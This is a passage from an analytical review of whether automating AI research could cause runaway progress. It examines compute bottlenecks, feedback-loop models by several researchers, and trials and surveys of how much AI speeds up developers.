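The first version of the estimate uses raw computing power as its measure of compute. When wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose about 2.58%. This elasticity of substitution implies that labor can replace compute easily enough that a shortage of chips need not stop an acceleration.

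The second version counted near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to a company's largest training runs. If the next model takes ten times as much compute to train, a realistic test may also take ten times as much. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

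Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right. The first uses better data. But accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it always equalled one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of possible near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs in the second version. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

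The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of method and data. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, and to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they used only data from 2020 onwards. Neither result is clearly above 1, though Whitfill and Wu call both qualitatively similar to their main one. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive.

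### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

The two versions differ over whether researchers need larger experiments as models grow. The history of language models gives some evidence that they do. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where that gain came from.

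They changed the components of a small model one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of neural network. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind current language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives an early form of transformer a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, adds another 3.7-fold.

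In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which counts every tenfold improvement equally. Some of the yearly gains that researchers measured may therefore have come from using the same inventions at a larger scale. For example, a series of ever-larger modern transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over a simpler transformer stays at twofold.

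If the number and power of chips stopped growing, this part of the gain would stop too. Automated researchers would have to make up for it with inventions, which might be hard to recognize because an improvement that matters at large scale can look modest or even harmful in a small test. Josephson (2025) similarly reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

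The 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. The figure is also sensitive to the trend for LSTMs. The study stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the progress from training models to reason at length.

A slowdown in compute growth is a realistic possibility. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that continued scaling would require the build-out to accelerate, although AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. OpenAI's projections imply that its compute growth will slow after about 2028. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the effect of a slowdown by assuming that growth in time horizons stays proportional to growth in compute. If compute grew at half its past rate, a time horizon that used to double every four months would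 double every eight. Because the model assumes that the past relationship will continue, it cannot show what would happen if agents learned to get more out of each chip.

### How high the ceiling might be

Davidson argues that automated researchers would find ways around a shortage of chips. Sceptics often use an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing. With equal weights on labour and compute, that would limit AI progress to about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers a laboratory had. Davidson finds a limit below ten times implausible. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which would put the limit at 32 times or higher.

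One of Davidson's reasons is that the manufacturing estimates reflect changes in the number of workers, while automated researchers could also become smarter and think faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, with a median answer of six times. He also notes that the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so nobody knows whether the formula works when labour grows a thousandfold.

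The limit on research effort also depends on how much of that effort comes from compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending at frontier laboratories. If compute has a weight of two thirds instead of one half, the limit at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32-fold to about 7.6-fold. At an elasticity of exactly 1 there is no limit, but ten times as much labour with the same chips would increase research effort only about 2.2-fold.

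### Getting more from the same chips

The simplest way to save compute is to run smaller experiments. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes how Karpathy, an AI researcher, spent months tuning the training of a small model by hand, then left an agent to work on it overnight. The agent found adjustments he had missed. If experiments at one thousandth of full scale were as informative as full-scale ones, a laboratory could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one at full scale. Small experiments work best for testing changes that help equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the small improvements they tested were of this kind. Small experiments work less well for testing a new design like the transformer.

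For such designs, researchers can run tests at several small sizes and extrapolate the trend, but the extrapolation can be wrong. The rule that Chinchilla scaling replaced was based partly on models that were too small, and it recommended too little data for large ones.

Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. He argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were essential. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim. But if much of the measured progress came from using old inventions at larger scale, steady progress does not show that researchers can find new ones without large experiments.

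Automated researchers could also save compute by choosing experiments better, spending longer on each design and stopping unpromising runs early. Current agents seem to have plenty of room for improvement. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a coding agent repeated eight research projects on more powerful chips, and the average score an AI reviewer gave its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent's ability to design experiments was the limiting factor.

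Thinking more before choosing experiments may help AI use compute more efficiently, but the evidence is uncertain. In *TasteVal*, a set-up that made Claude Opus 5.0 do this used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53% higher total cost. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Better choices can also save only the compute spent on avoidable experiments. If nine out of ten experiments are avoidable, perfect judgement cuts the compute needed to a tenth, but no further, because the remaining experiments still have to run.

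More efficient software would let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Some of these gains are limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, which can at most become twice as efficient. Training algorithms have more room to improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Davidson considers this a serious problem for the objection, which assumes that the supply of experiments is fixed.

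However, Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms make the final training run more efficient by the same proportion as they do experiments. A laboratory that uses the gain to train a more capable model cannot run more near-frontier experiments than before. Better algorithms therefore ease the compute bottleneck only if researchers can learn what they need from models well below the frontier.

Davidson adds that a laboratory needs only one good way around the bottleneck. It might improve training data, or the software that lets models use tools, without running many large experiments. Nobody has shown how much progress these methods could produce on their own.

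He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, even allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as better software alone achieving, in less than a year, the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. He expects a shortage of chips to matter mainly in the later stages, but says it could matter much sooner.

### An experiment to settle the question

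Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each achieves. This would avoid a problem with the company data, where successful laboratories may both hire more people and buy more chips, making it hard to tell which caused the progress. If researchers with a tenth of the compute made nearly as many useful discoveries, experimental compute would be less of a bottleneck than sceptics think.

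They would combine this with tests of whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. Otherwise, researchers with small budgets might appear productive by finding many improvements that fail in large runs. Another experiment would separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. If most progress came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an intelligence explosion less likely.

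Cost is the main obstacle to testing whether compute limits research, because checking that an improvement works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which very few organizations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues would ideally have laboratories vary both labour and compute at random, and suggest using AI agents instead of people to make this cheaper. Agents would also let a laboratory test much larger increases in labour, perhaps a hundredfold, without adding chips. But the results might not apply to more capable agents that design better experiments.

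The easiest way to estimate how much compute limits research is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, and they have never run a laboratory where researchers are almost free but chips are not.

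## When the feedback loop would sustain itself

Chips limit automated research, and so does the growing difficulty of finding improvements as researchers use up the easy ones. AI progress would keep speeding up on its own only if each improvement sped up research by more than this difficulty slowed it. Cunningham and colleagues express this comparison as a condition that people can check against data.

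### Ideas that get harder to find

The condition builds on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology advances. For AI, let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the number of researchers. In the version that Toby Ord (2026) gives in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the equation is

improvement in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate work and get in one another's way, so twice as many researchers may achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β is greater than zero, so each further percentage gain takes more work than the last.

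Suppose λ and β are both 1 and a laboratory's staff stays the same size. A then grows by the same amount every year, so if the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. To keep doubling its efficiency every year, the laboratory would have to double its staff every year. Jones's theory likewise attributes steady technological growth to a growing number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a stable rate.

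The ratio λ/β is the return to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run when research effort doubles once. In the example it is 1.

### Adding AI to the equation

Cunningham and colleagues replace the number of researchers with research effort, which combines people, AI agents and experimental compute. This creates a feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. With the number of people and chips held constant, the acceleration sustains itself if

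return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

The product on the left is the loop gain, which is how much further progress one unit of AI progress causes through AI's contribution to research. If the gain is 0.5, a 1% improvement in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.5%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. A 2024 study found that efficiency tripled each year. Staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Effort and efficiency therefore grew at about the same rate, which gives a return of about 1.

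To estimate how much capability responds to efficiency, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute. Models have gained about 6.5 ECI points each time training compute rose by a factor of e (about 2.7), so the value is 6.5, which is equivalent to about 4.5 points per doubling.

There is almost no evidence about how research effort responds to capability, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the response would have to be. For 1 × ε × 6.5 to exceed 1, ε must exceed about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency would double research effort, just enough for the next doubling to take no longer than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7,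 so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

### A loop below the threshold

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the preview of Claude Code. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

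In the formula, this uplift gives a loop gain of (ln 4 ÷ 16) × 6.5, or about 0.56. To reach a gain of 1, AI would have had to multiply research effort by nearly 12 over the same 16 points.

With a fixed number of people and chips, a gain of 0.56 would only reduce the slowdown. In the earlier example, the doublings would take 12, 16 and 22 months instead of 12, 24 and 48. But laboratories are still hiring people and buying chips, and the loop multiplies the effect of these outside inputs. If new chips improve efficiency by 1%, the loop adds another 0.56%, then 0.32%, then 0.18% and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%.

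A laboratory with this gain would therefore eventually progress about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. This figure illustrates the formula and is not a measurement, and it assumes the gain stays constant long enough for the later rounds to take effect. A gain of 0.8 would make progress five times as fast, and a gain of 0.9 ten times. The weak conclusion, that AI progress gets faster, therefore doesn't require the loop to come close to the threshold. A loop that never sustains itself could even produce the acceleration that the strong conclusion needs, as long as the supply of people and chips keeps growing.

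The calculation leaves out a separate feedback loop through inference. If AI reduces the compute needed to run trained models, a laboratory can run more research agents on the same chips, and those agents can look for ways to reduce it further. This would add to the gain and could push the total above 1 even if the main loop alone stayed below 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the inference loop is weak at present, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment stopped finding improvements after spending a few thousand dollars.

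### Growth spurts

A loop can also be strong enough to sustain itself for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. They expect spurts because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model development than others. It may do best at work whose results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and do worse at designing new kinds of model.

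For example, suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training needs 55% as much computing power as before, so it becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to the same process could never make training more than twice as efficient as it was originally. The process now uses only 9% of the computing power that training needs, down from 50%, so improving it by another 1% does much less for the next model. If the loop gain was 2 at the start and nothing else changed, it would now be about 0.36.

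A spurt can also end because a process reaches its limit, as when code already uses most of a chip's capacity. In either case, a laboratory whose progress accelerated for six months could not safely assume that the acceleration would continue. It would need to know which parts of the work had improved and how much computing power the other parts used.

### Estimates that assume full automation

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop as it was in mid-2026, when people still did much of the work. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen once AI could do all the work, if the number of chips stayed the same.

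They explain the answer with a simple model in which AI researchers write papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows to a halt. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in 1.5 months. If the number of papers rises by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

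The feedback loop sustains itself if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before, which is equivalent to a return to research above 1. The other two terms in Cunningham and colleagues' condition drop out because doubling efficiency directly doubles the number of AI researchers.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this return from several fields. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. After allowing for improvements that the data left out, they put the return for AI software at about 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and some might not have happened with a fixed number of chips. That range includes values on both sides of the threshold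 of 1, so the loop might or might not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' value is exactly 1, so their finding that the loop is currently too weak is little evidence about what full automation would do.

Progress could be very fast even if the feedback loop did not sustain itself. If AI software took a month to become twice as good after full automation, and the return to research were 0.7, each later doubling would take 35% longer than the one before. The software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare that to the recent yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

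*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the result if the remaining tasks are automated quickly enough. The simulation assumes this automation and does not forecast when laboratories will achieve it.

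Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50% that better software alone would sustain an acceleration, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two chip feedback loops may be stronger, but they depend on factories, so a laboratory could not run them on its own.

Models like these usually leave out the limit Trammell describes on how finely laboratories can divide research. Even with that limit, he thinks automating R&D will probably lead to a technological explosion.

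### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows why rapid improvement in AI doesn't necessarily mean that the loop has passed the threshold. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, somewhat like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. This number is the boost that better AI gives to later research, divided by the rate at which that research gets harder. Only the part of the boost that survives review, testing and training counts. The effect of a small improvement grows from one model to the next if the reproduction number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1.

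Doubling research spending would speed up progress, but in Burtsev's basic model it would not change the reproduction number. Rapid progress can therefore come from money and chips alone, and a feedback loop that has just passed the threshold for sustaining itself may look like an ordinary acceleration.

The speed of the feedback loop also depends on how long it takes to turn an improvement into a better research tool. If the reproduction number is 2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however much research the laboratory does in between.

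Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback. Without feedback, his model reaches a threshold for broadly competent AI after 24 years and one for superintelligence after 96. Feedback too weak ever to pass the critical point shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. The strongest feedback shortens them to 4.5 and just under 5 years. In every simulation, the reproduction number eventually falls as AI nears the limit of the current approach to building it. Burtsev chose the strengths of feedback for illustration, so these times are not evidence about when AI will reach either threshold.

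In his model, several laboratories can also be above the threshold together when none is above it alone. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains 0.25 from each of the other two through published ideas, shared software and people changing jobs. The combined reproduction number is 1.1. An estimate from one company's staff could therefore miss part of the loop.

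Passing the threshold would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. It does in the usual equations, but Ord shows that this is because they treat improvement as continuous. In reality, a laboratory has to improve its AI in steps, for instance by training a new model. Ord calls the time each step takes the "generation time". If it never falls below one month, a laboratory can complete at most 12 steps in a year, and 12 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one.

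Growth could become infinite only if generation times shrank towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a limited period. Ord gives an example that meets this condition, from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In 1985 Solomonoff imagined AI researchers that double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast themselves, so that each doubling takes half as long as the last. Eth and Davidson argue that laboratories could keep shortening training runs by using some of their efficiency gains for speed. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, so he considers the default outcome of a strong loop to be growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Ruling out infinite growth makes very little practical difference, since 12 large improvements in a year could still outpace any attempt to adapt.

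### Why the estimates disagree

Naam gives the lowest estimate. He estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which implies a gain of about 0.1 to 0.2. He expects that AI will eventually be able to improve itself without human help, but with diminishing returns. He thinks a runaway loop would need accelerating returns, which he doubts will come without a major conceptual breakthrough.

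| Estimate | How much research AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | As much as in mid-2026 | 9% more effort per ECI point, when 15% is needed |
| Naam | As much as current data show | Loop 5 to 10 times too weak |
| Eth and Davidson | All research on AI software | Return to research of 0.5 to 2, when more than 1 is needed |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors | Infinite growth within six years |
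| Burtsev | More as capability rises | Above or below the threshold, depending on the assumed strength of feedback |

Most of the disagreement is about which situation to model. Naam, like Cunningham and colleagues, starts from what AI contributes now, while Eth, Davidson and their co-authors start from complete automation. The loop could be far too weak to sustain itself today and still become strong enough later.

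The data also allow different conclusions about the present. The table below recalculates the loop gain from Cunningham and colleagues' formula, changing one input at a time.

| Change | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| The true uplift is twofold rather than fourfold | 0.28 |
| The fourfold uplift applies only to human work, which makes up a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year rather than threefold | 0.38 |
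| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold | 1.2 |

The gain of 0.19 is close to Naam's estimate. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a given uplift in people's work adds less to research as a whole, because research also uses chips, so the true gain could well be as low as 0.19. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress they cite is tenfold a year, which would put the loop above the threshold even with the same uplift. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, because laboratories now spend much more on coding agents. Outsiders can't tell how much faster without knowing how the laboratories divide their budgets.

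Spending data would also allow a check that doesn't depend on what engineers report. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which implies that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more agents. Under their formula, at 30%, the loop could sustain itself only if agents took up just over half of all R&D spending. At 15%, it could not do so even if agents took up the entire budget. But the research dates from 2023, before laboratories used agents this way.

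The value of 6.5 is uncertain for a different reason. It assumes that better algorithms can substitute for training compute, while Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important inventions helped mainly at large scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping past a point set by the available training compute, so capability would eventually stop rising if the number of chips were fixed. But they also suggest that researchers may have found inventions that suit large training runs because computing power was growing, and that a laboratory with no new chips would have reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

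Finally, the gain may be rising. The 9% is an average over 16 points, but the condition depends on what the next point would add. Suppose AI had doubled research effort over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%, and the loop would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is probably increasing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They would like a randomized trial to measure how much extra capability adds to researchers' productivity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise lists better visibility into the automation of AI R&D as its first priority.

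## Self-reported and measured speed-ups of people using AI

The loop gain of 0.56 depends on Anthropic staff's own estimate of a fourfold uplift. The evidence for premise 3, that using AI for research speeds up progress despite bottlenecks, therefore relies partly on how well people can judge their own speed. The best-known experiment on this found that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps.

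### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years. It paid them $150 an hour.

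The developers listed real tasks from their projects, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers had defined each task before the coin toss, AI could not make them look more productive just by producing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

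Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. Many of the likely causes were specific to the setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers already knew the projects well, but only 44% of them had used Cursor before.

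The slowdown result is outdated because it comes from old models. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what METR measured matters more, because most of the later evidence is self-reported. Inexperience with the tools may explain part of that gap, but that explanation would not apply to laboratory staff who use agents all day.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

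METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference.

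METR does not trust these estimates, because the people and tasks most likely to show a large gain were missing. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours alone but two hours with AI.

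A trial can miss a large speed-up if developers leave out the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each, with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial finds no speed-up.

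Some of this happened in the first trial too. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Agents made the problem worse. They also made time harder to measure, because a developer can work on something else while an agent runs. One developer in the second trial finished none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to the no-AI group.

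METR concludes that its new estimates are probably too low. It thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

### What people say they gain

Surveys avoid the problem of participants refusing to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked in three different ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For speed, the median answer was 3 times. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

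In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), by October employees were claiming gains of up to 12 times in informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence.

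The results of the METR survey and the Anthropic poll may differ for several reasons. Anthropic's researchers had a better model and more practice, and the questions were different. METR's sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI.

All these answers require people to imagine a hypothetical month of work. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their answers accordingly. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public results from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

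### From faster coding to a faster project

A second problem is that people change what they work on once AI makes some tasks quicker. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of uplift, which can differ greatly for the same person, as a research project shows.

Suppose the project takes a researcher 100 days without AI. The researcher spends half of that time coding and half reading, planning and interpreting results. AI makes the coding four times as fast but does not help with anything else.

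- **Uplift on old tasks.** If the researcher does exactly the same project, the coding takes 12.5 days and the rest still takes 50. The project takes 62.5 days, so it goes 1.6 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again.
- **Uplift on new tasks.** The researcher might instead keep spending 50 days on coding and write four times as much code, for instance to test more variations. Without AI, that larger project would have taken 200 days of coding and 50 of other work. Measured this way, the researcher is 2.5 times as fast.
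- **Uplift in value.** Four times as much code with the same amount of thought is probably not worth 2.5 times as much. If the value of the work is the square root of code multiplied by other work, the larger project is worth √4, or twice as much.

A fourfold gain on coding therefore becomes a twofold gain in the researcher's output. Research also needs chips for experiments. Kwa (2026) cites a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of research grows as researchers' output to the power 0.55. If the supply of chips stays the same, doubling output speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5.

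The three measures move further apart as AI gets faster. The table repeats the calculation for other coding speeds, before any allowance for chips.

| Coding speed with AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 20 times | 1.9 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

METR shows that uplift in value lies between the other two measures as long as people divide their time sensibly. A survey that asks how long this month's work would have taken without AI measures the last column, which is the highest of the three. This may be why METR's respondents gave a higher figure for speed than for value.

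Anthropic's poll tried to avoid the problem by asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway. That should produce the smallest of the three figures. But if coding takes up half of a project, even instant coding can only double the project's speed. For a true fourfold speed-up, AI would have to save three quarters of the time the project used to take. AI may help enough with planning and analysis to do that, but METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys were thinking of the tasks they do now rather than those they would have done anyway.

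Some of those tasks would never have been done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. If the job took the engineer a month, it would count as a 48-fold speed-up. But no company would have assigned someone to it for four years, so it was worth much less than four years of an engineer's normal work. METR calls such work a "Cadillac task".

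Records of what people did with AI can have the same bias. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate how much time Claude Code saved them in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they used it for. METR treats these estimates as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity and suggests that the real gain was substantially lower.

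### Eight times as much code

A typical Anthropic engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024, a figure that does not depend on anyone's memory. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies for a researcher's total output. The analysis is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the new code is as good as the old, the square-root formula gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8, for eight times as much code. The uplift hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less of their time coding, and would have to code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. The extra time for other work would bring the uplift to 2.75. If code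 is a very good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time coding, at only about four times the old speed, and the uplift would be about 3.1.

Code quality is a bigger uncertainty. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

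Kwa doubts that wordier AI code explains most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter. Newer models do not seem much wordier than those of late 2025. He suggests that some of the extra code may be barely useful. For example, his colleagues have had AI build a web page to monitor their agents, or redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. People may also write more code because it has become fun.

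His central estimate is that coding agents alone give about a 2.5-fold uplift. Any help with other work would add to it. Replacing the fourfold figure with 2.5 in Cunningham and colleagues' formula lowers the loop gain from 0.56 to 0.37.

### From code to finished software

More code helps only if it ends up in something that people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier.

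The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for two types of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while a coding agent writes and edits code alongside the developer.

| Stage of the work | Autocomplete | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | +36% | +109% |
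| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | +10% | +20% |

Including a third type of tool, agents that work on their own until they finish a task, brought the total increase to 180% for commits and 50% for projects. Releases rose by about 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the gain shrinks between commits and releases because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means extra code is a very poor substitute for the people who handle it.

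Demirer and colleagues' values for autocomplete imply a low ceiling on gains. Even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by about 59%, at the stage after that by 32%, and releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete already had roughly this effect. Agents can do more because they also take on later stages, such as preparing a pull request. The researchers warn that their model is highly stylized, so the ceiling is best treated as an illustration of the mechanism.

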